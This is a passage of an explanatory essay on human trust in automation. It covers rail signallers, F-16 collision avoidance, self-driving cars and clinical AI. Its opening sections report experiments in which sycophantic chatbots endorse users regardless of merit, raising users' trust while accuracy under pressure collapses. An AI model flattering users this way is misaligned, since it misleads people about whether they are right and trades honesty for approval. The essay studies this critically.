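The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. Those with the agreeable chatbot became 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more. Across the experiments that reported percentages for trust, agreement raised trust in the chatbot's competence by 6% to 8% and in its integrity by 6% to 9%. People were also 13% more likely to want to use it again.

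A chatbot that would take either side in a quarrel is not working towards either person's goal, whatever its tone. Its agreement is a surface cue that users mistake for goal alignment. People who ask for advice about a quarrel usually want to understand it or end it, and an adviser who takes their side seems to share that goal, as a loyal friend would.

The forum result suggests that such agreement is weak evidence that the user is right. Suppose that half the people who ask about a conflict are in the right, and that a chatbot supports 90% of them, along with 51% of those in the wrong. Its support should then raise a user's estimate of being right from 50% to about 64%. Support from an adviser who backed only 10% of those in the wrong would raise it to 90%, even if the two replies were word for word the same.

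Participants often described the agreeable chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", so they seem to have believed they were getting a judgement. Some people do only want comfort, though, and an agreeable reply may be exactly what they asked for.

One of the experiments, with 804 people, tested replies that agreed or disagreed with the user, each written in either a warm, human-like style or a neutral one. Agreement raised trust in both the chatbot's competence and its integrity. The warm style had no significant effect on trust overall, although agreement increased trust in the chatbot's integrity less when the reply was also warm. In another experiment, people trusted a reply more if they believed a human had written it, but agreement swayed their judgement about as much when they thought it came from an AI. Labelling replies as AI-written may therefore make users more wary without making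 them less susceptible to agreement.

Cheng and colleagues compared replies that approved of the user with replies that disapproved, but had no neutral condition. The difference in trust could therefore mean that flattery raised trust or that criticism lowered it. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared a version of GPT-5.4-mini that had no special instructions with three versions instructed to be objective, mildly flattering or strongly flattering. In one test of accuracy, a simulated user kept challenging the model's answer.

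| Version | Agreed with the user's stated view | Right under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 54.8% | 81.9% |
| No special instructions | 71.7% | 59.6% |
| Strongly flattering | 89.5% | 8.7% |

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version, and another 198 each use one version for feedback on their emails. People rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version with no instructions. The flattering versions scored no higher than that version on any of these measures. This suggests that people trust a chatbot less when it criticizes them, and that flattering them more than usual does little to increase their trust. But with only about 50 people using each version in each study, small gains could have gone unnoticed.

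The ratings do not show that people dislike accuracy itself. Policy opinions have no agreed right answer, and participants saw that the objective version disagreed with them more but never saw the test in which it did much better. The objective version's feedback on emails also did not lead to significantly better final drafts, so people who preferred an agreeable version lost little in that task.

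Users can also recognise flattery. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), people rated highly flattering chatbots as much more sycophantic than less flattering ones, a difference of 2.32 standard deviations. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes Reddit users who stopped trusting ChatGPT's evaluations because it agreed with every correction, though only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned a problem with trust. Flattery may be easiest to notice when the user knows they are wrong, or when a researcher asks about it. Someone who believes they were right in a quarrel has less reason to be suspicious of a chatbot that agrees with them.

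### The case for friendly wording

If a chatbot is usually right, people who avoid it lose more than those who trust it slightly too much. Some participants in Yazan and colleagues' study checked every answer because they wrongly assumed the questions were too difficult for a chatbot. A friendlier manner might help such people use a capable system they would otherwise avoid.

Reani and colleagues cite research in which human-like design increased people's adoption of AI systems and their intention to use them. Díaz and colleagues cite studies in which a chatbot's human-like language increased customers' intention to buy, but that may benefit the seller more than the customer. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 60 people used sliders to adjust the personality of a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 and reported greater trust in it. They may have valued the control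 more than any particular personality, and the increase in trust does not show that they used the chatbot better.

Yazan and colleagues, however, cite a study in which sounding competent made people more willing to accept a chatbot, but a warm manner did not. They also describe an experiment in which users trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its advice was worse.

Whether making a chatbot friendlier helps people depends on how many more of them use it as a result and how much accuracy it loses. Suppose someone gets 60% of questions right alone and uses a neutral chatbot, which is right 90% of the time, for half of them. They get 75% right overall. If warmth training lowers the chatbot's accuracy by 7.4 percentage points, to 82.6%, the person must use it for about two-thirds of the questions to do as well. If they use it for every question because it is friendlier,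 they will get 82.6% right. Someone who already used the neutral chatbot for every question would fall from 90% to 82.6%.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that training a chatbot on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, might make it friendly without making it less accurate, but they did not test this.

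## Evidence from pooled studies, workplaces and roads

An experiment on trust often involves a few dozen people and a single task, so its result depends partly on chance and partly on the task. Meta-analyses reduce the role of chance by averaging the results of many studies. Field studies follow people who use automation for real work or travel, but researchers have much less control over what happens.

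### Averages across many studies

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) collected 29 studies of trust in robots, including 10 with usable correlations and 11 with usable experiments. It sorted the robots' features into performance, such as reliability and false alarms, and attributes, such as personality and human likeness. The average correlation with trust was 0.34 for performance and 0.03 for attributes, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these correlations shows that performance could account for about 12% of the variation in trust, and attributes for about 0.1%.

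These two groups do not exactly match depth and surface features. The performance group included transparency, which is not a depth feature, and the attribute group included how close the robot was to the person, which has little to do with its appearance.

An average near zero can also hide real effects that cancel out. For example, if a human-like face had a correlation of 0.30 with trust in robots that greet hotel guests and −0.24 with trust in robots that weld car doors, the average would be 0.03, even though the face matters in both jobs. The pooled correlations came from only ten studies, too few to show which features help in which jobs.

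Schaefer, Chen and colleagues (2016) pooled studies of automation in general in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation*. Thirty studies compared groups or conditions, and 16 reported correlations. In the comparisons, changes to the automation altered trust by an average of 0.53 standard deviations, and differences between users altered it by 0.49. In the correlational studies, trust was more strongly correlated with features of the automation (0.41) than with characteristics of its users (0.16). The features of the automation included both what a system can do and how it looks and communicates, so these averages do not show whether reliability or appearance affects trust more.

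*Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock, Kessler and colleagues, 2021) updated the 2011 meta-analysis and identified several more influences on trust. In *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues combined 65 articles on chatbots, robots, automated vehicles and plain algorithms, and found that both the AI's reliability and its human likeness significantly predicted trust. The near-zero figure for robots' attributes in 2011 is therefore poor evidence that appearance has no effect.

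People may also respond warmly to a human-like robot without working better with it. Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch (2021), in *A meta-analysis on the effectiveness of anthropomorphism in human-robot interaction*, pooled 78 studies with around 6,000 participants. Human-like design had a medium positive effect overall, mostly on how people perceived the robots, but it did not improve task performance.

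The pooled results make it likely that performance usually affects trust more than appearance does, at least over the ranges tested. But as in the individual experiments, the ranking depends on how much researchers varied each feature. A short task can favour appearance, as with Yuksel and colleagues' attractive agents. Showing participants the correct result after every trial favours reliability, because most users learn how reliable a system is much more slowly than that.

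### Rail signallers and a system they knew well

Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018) point out in *Understanding Is Key* that laboratory participants are usually novices who use the system only briefly, and that their rewards for doing well only stand in for what is at stake in a real job. Balfe and colleagues instead studied signallers at four British rail control centres, who had all used the same automation for at least five years.

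The system, Automated Route Setting (ARS), uses the timetable to set a route for each train and sets the order of trains when some are late. It does not show which route it is about to set, so signallers must predict it from experience. They can switch ARS off, but more often they leave it running and overrule it in particular places, by disabling it on one stretch of track or setting a route before it does.

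A researcher observed signallers at eight workstations, three times at each, and recorded every five seconds what the signaller was doing. Every observation ran from 4:30 to 6 pm so that the traffic would be nearly the same. The 24 observations covered 21 signallers, all men. On average, they spent 48% of the time only monitoring, 9% intervening and 22% on matters unrelated to signalling, such as chatting or making tea.

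Signallers' behaviour varied much more than the traffic did. They spent between 1% and 19% of their time intervening, and between 4% and 66% on unrelated matters. One signaller chose not to use ARS at all.

Afterwards, the signallers rated their agreement with 19 statements, ending with "I trust ARS". Overall trust was neutral, though three men strongly disagreed with the last statement. The signallers all agreed that ARS performed well when trains were running normally, but strongly disagreed that it coped well with disruption. Most also thought it less competent than themselves. A signaller could sensibly hold all these views and still leave ARS on, since it saves work when trains are running normally and he can take over when one breaks down.

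Balfe and colleagues compared the eight signallers who intervened least for their workstation with the five who intervened most. Those who intervened least were more likely to say that they trusted ARS, could rely on it, and understood how it worked and why it made its decisions, and less likely to call it unpredictable. Signallers who spent more time on unrelated matters also found ARS easier to understand and had more confidence in its decisions, even when they were unsure about them. Time spent monitoring was not clearly related to any of the ratings.

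The signallers who intervened least and those who intervened most differed on more statements about understanding than about any other factor. They differed on only one of the six statements about reliability and competence. The researchers suggest that in real safety-critical work, understanding and feedback may matter more than reliability or competence. This would differ greatly from the pasteurisation plant, where the machine's competence mattered most.

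A simpler explanation is that reliability hardly varied. All the signallers used the same dependable system, and comparing them can only detect the effects of things that differed between them. They all thought ARS handled disruption poorly, which may well have lowered everyone's trust and helped to produce the neutral average, but could not explain why some signallers intervened more than others. If the four centres had used systems with very different error rates, reliability might have come first.

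The sample is also too small to rank understanding above reliability. The published test results imply that the two groups differed by about 1.6 standard deviations on the two statements about understanding and by about 1.4 on being able to rely on ARS. With 13 people, those figures are practically the same. The researchers also tested 19 statements against three kinds of activity, so about three of the 57 comparisons would probably have been significant by chance. They found nine, more than chance would usually produce, but some of the nine may still be due to chance.

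One of the nine is odd because ARS does not announce its routes to anyone, yet signallers who intervened least were more likely to agree that it "gives explicit information on its intended actions". They may have learned to predict ARS so well that it seemed to be telling them what it would do. Or they may have liked the system and rated it highly on everything, in which case their ratings of understanding may also reflect that approval.

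It is also unclear whether understanding reduced intervention. Frequent intervention could itself limit understanding, because a signaller who keeps setting routes before ARS can do so has fewer chances to see what it would have done. The observations recorded how often signallers intervened but not whether intervening made the trains more punctual, so the signaller who intervened most may have had the best-calibrated trust.

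### Fighter pilots and the system that takes the controls

Signallers can usually correct a poor routing decision before it does much damage, but a fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a steep dive cannot pull out of it. The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) exists partly for this situation. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, then returns control to the pilot.

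Pilots did not welcome the system. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021) reports that it had been in development since at least 1983 and met fierce resistance despite its potential to save lives. Koltai, Ho and colleagues learned from interviews for *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* that some people in the Air Force believed such crashes "weed out the weak", which implies that a good pilot would never need the system.

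Its designers ranked three principles, from most to least important: the system must do no harm, it must not impede the pilot, and it must avoid collisions. This order makes sense even for a device meant to prevent collisions, because it can't prevent any if pilots turn it off.

It could impede a pilot mainly through nuisance activations, pull-ups that start before the pilot thinks they are necessary. Warnings based on height above the ground had not solved the problem, so engineers measured time instead. Test pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up at the limit of their comfort, and rated how anxious they felt. The engineers then compared the timing of these pull-ups with the latest point at which the aircraft could still clear the ground.

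The gap between the two was about 1.5 seconds. If the system acts within that gap, it does not seem to interfere, because most pilots would already have pulled up, and there is still time to miss the ground. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that Auto-GCAS did not activate sooner than they would have acted.

*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports interviews with fifteen test pilots about what made them trust the system. Avoiding false alarms was the most important influence, followed by the system's success in preventing collisions. The pilots also liked that its manoeuvre matched their training. Two arrowheads on the display moved towards each other as the aircraft approached the point of activation, which helped the pilots anticipate when the system would activate.

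False alarms probably matter so much because pilots experience them far more often than rescues. If one flight in 100,000 involves a real emergency and the system activates needlessly on one flight in 1,000, pilots will experience about 100 needless activations and at most one rescue over 100,000 flights. They would notice if needless activations fell by half, but few would ever notice if the system's success rate in real emergencies rose from 90% to 98%, even though that would save eight more aircraft in every hundred emergencies.

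The timing of the pull-up also affects how well the system's goals match the pilot's. A system that pulls up at a comfortable height could prevent every crash and still ruin a low-level attack. In Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust*, Lyons similarly describes an earlier system that annoyed people because it had "zero shared intent with its users". The timing of Auto-GCAS's pull-up served both reliability and goal alignment, so the pilots' trust cannot be credited to either alone.

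The test pilots also trusted the system before flying with it, because they knew and respected the engineers. Ordinary pilots did not have this advantage. *Trust Research in AFRL* (Lyons, 2021) summarises a three-year study of F-16 squadrons as they began to use Auto-GCAS.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots surveyed | 142 | 100 | 77 |
| Pilots interviewed | 168 | 131 | 103 |
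| Trust | Highly variable, moderate at best | Moderate to high | Very high and universal |
| Activation rate | about 10% | about 20% | about 34% |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced an activation. If so, by the third year about two-thirds had never felt the system take over, but they trusted it. Lyons attributes much of the change to stories of pilots the system had saved. A widely shared video of one rescue, involving a student pilot, became almost legendary.

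Unlike a polished display, such a video is evidence about a depth feature, but it shows only one carefully chosen flight. Film of needless activations would be less memorable, even if there were a hundred of them. Over the same three years, pilots also learned more about the system, and instructors had them practise the same recovery by triggering it themselves. There was no comparison group, and fewer pilots answered the survey each year, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise in trust came from the video.

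A new kind of nuisance activation began to worry pilots in the second year, but their trust remained high. By the third year, a fix was on its way, and pilots understood the problem, could predict it and could do something about it. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) also reports that in the first year some pilots attributed faults to hardware problems rather than to the system as a whole. These results fit those from the signallers and the finding from the pasteurisation plant that a predictable fault does less harm to trust. They also suggest that a test pilot mentioned in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) was too pessimistic in thinking that a single mistake would probably make pilots turn the system off.

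Universal trust may not be well calibrated, though. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe the system will always save them may fly more aggressively. The arrowheads could encourage this because they show how close the aircraft is to the last safe moment. Ho and colleagues also found that the arrowheads might change how pilots fly on operations. A display that reports a depth feature accurately can still lead people to take risks the designers did not expect.

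### Drivers judging cars they have never used

Most people who give an opinion on self-driving cars have much less evidence to base it on than an F-16 pilot has. Lee and Kolodge analysed comments from two large US surveys of drivers, with 7,947 responses in 2016 and 8,517 in 2017. John Lee explains in *Trust, Control, and Communication in the Transport Network* that the survey asked how much people would trust a vehicle with self-driving technology to operate "without a human driver's input". Drivers gave a rating and then explained it in their own words.

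To analyse so many comments, Lee and Kolodge used structural topic modelling. The method finds groups of words that tend to occur in the same comments, such as "proven", "safe" and "control", and treats each group as a topic. It then estimates whether a topic becomes more common from one year to the next, or is more common among people who gave lower ratings.

The analysis produced 13 topics. People who wrote about long testing tended to have high trust, while those who wrote about hacking and glitches tended to have low trust. Some people trusted the technology because they assumed regulators would not allow an unsafe car on the road. Others wanted to wait until the technology had matured. One driver gave no reason and wrote, "I just don't feel comfortable with a car operating on its own".

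Ratings were less favourable in 2017. More comments that year mentioned crashes involving self-driving cars, and more of the comments about waiting for the technology to mature were negative. News reports probably contributed to this. But the reasons people gave may not be what caused their ratings, as with the comments about websites that Fogg and colleagues collected.

The comments are mostly about depth features, including safety, security and control, but the drivers had almost no direct evidence of these. Someone who writes "not proven enough" is concerned about reliability without having seen the system succeed or fail. Surveys like this can therefore make reliability look like the main influence on trust when people are responding to reputation, news coverage or general unease.

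Lee connects the unease with research on "dread risk", the risk people feel when they can neither see nor control a danger. They may judge such a risk to be a thousand times greater than one they control. People could therefore trust one car much more than another with the same crash rate if it lets them see what it has detected and ask it to slow down, although neither feature proves that the car is safe.

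Lee also suggests that the basis of trust changes with the evidence people have. People who know a car only through society at large think mainly about its purpose, and their distrust is a fear of betrayal. People who have used it think more about its performance, and are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed. This is still a proposal, because the survey did not follow anyone from before they used the car to after.

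Brands also influence people's trust in products they have never used. In *Effects of brand and brand trust on initial trust in fully automated driving system*, Japanese drivers rated how much they would trust fully self-driving cars from nine manufacturers. Their trust differed significantly between brands, although none of them had tried a car that could drive itself anywhere without help. A firm's record with ordinary cars is some evidence of its care in engineering, but much weaker evidence of its software's ability to recognise a cyclist at night.

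### After the first few drives

Trust can change quickly once people use the automation. *Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) describes a study by Beggiato and colleagues (2015) of 15 drivers who were new to adaptive cruise control. The drivers read the manual, then drove the same route ten times over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, with no substantial declines.

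However, stable trust is not necessarily accurate. The drivers gradually forgot limitations that were described in the manual but that they had not encountered on the road. For example, if the manual says that the system may fail to detect motorcycles, and a driver encounters none in ten drives, the driver gradually forgets the warning but still has high trust in the system.

For this reason, *Trust in automated vehicles* argues for measuring experience by the number of different situations a person has encountered rather than by distance. Someone who has driven 20,000 kilometres on the same dry motorway may know less about the system's limits than someone who has driven 500 kilometres through towns, rain and roadworks. Similarly, a pharmacist who has used a prescription checker for years in a clinic that never treats children may know little about its limits with children's prescriptions.

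### Clinicians with an AI safety net

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) is a more recent field study of AI Consult, a tool used in 15 Nairobi clinics. The tool used a language model to check clinicians' notes and decisions during visits and alert them to possible errors. Like Auto-GCAS, it was designed to interrupt only for important problems. The study compared 39,849 visits by clinicians with and without the tool, and independent doctors judged a sample of them.

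Clinicians who had AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In a survey, all those who used it said it had improved the quality of their care, and three-quarters called the improvement substantial. The study measured errors more directly than trust, but errors could fall only if clinicians acted on some of the tool's good advice.

Korom and colleagues report that the tool's benefits depended partly on fitting it into clinicians' normal work and actively encouraging them to use it. A clinician with a full waiting room may ignore advice even from a system they consider accurate. Because the tool and the encouragement were introduced together, the results do not separate the effect of good advice from the effect of how the tool was introduced. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the research.

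### What buyers and operators can observe

Buyers choosing a product and operators using one every day have access to different evidence.

| Feature | Buyer before purchase | Trained operator after months of use |
|---|---|---|
| Look, voice and name | Visible at once | Visible, but familiar |
| Reliability in routine work | Reviews or a short trial | Personal experience, if the results are visible |
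| Behaviour in rare emergencies | Published tests and news reports | Training, tests and colleagues' stories |
| How it works | Advertising and the manual | Training and watching its decisions |
| Goals | The maker's claims | Cases where it chooses differently from the operator |

Surface features are most likely to influence buyers, who may have almost no other direct evidence. A hospital manager who watches a 20-minute demonstration of two prescription checkers can easily compare their screens, but can't tell an error rate of 5% from one of 2%. On 20 prescriptions, even the worse program would have about a 36% chance of making no mistakes, so both could look perfect.

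The pharmacist who uses the chosen program learns more about its mistakes but may have no say in whether the hospital keeps it. Appearance can therefore affect the choice of automation even if it has little effect on operators afterwards. Laboratory studies of newcomers may be a fair guide to the manager's decision but not to the pharmacist's daily reliance.

Experienced operators can also use details that a newcomer would not understand. A signaller who sees two late trains approaching a junction may know which one ARS will favour, and a pilot can tell whether a pull-up came too early. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics of trust* reports an experiment in which experienced pilots could distinguish reliable drones from unreliable ones. Giving the drones different names and suggesting different capabilities did not significantly affect the pilots'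 trust. This was a single study, and names might matter more if pilots had less evidence of how each drone performed.

Expertise can also distort people's trust in automation. Most of the signallers considered ARS less competent than themselves, but the study did not test whether they were right. Older test pilots told Koltai and colleagues that automation could not replace the pilot, and several pilots expected the older generation to be slowest to trust Auto-GCAS. Skilled people have more to compare a machine with, but they may also take more pride in doing the job by hand.

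F-16 pilots and car buyers cannot learn much about rare failures from personal experience. A pilot may fly a whole career without needing Auto-GCAS, and a car buyer may never meet the one kind of junction that the car mishandles. Both depend on tests run by other people, and on whether those reporting the results have a reason to leave out the failures.
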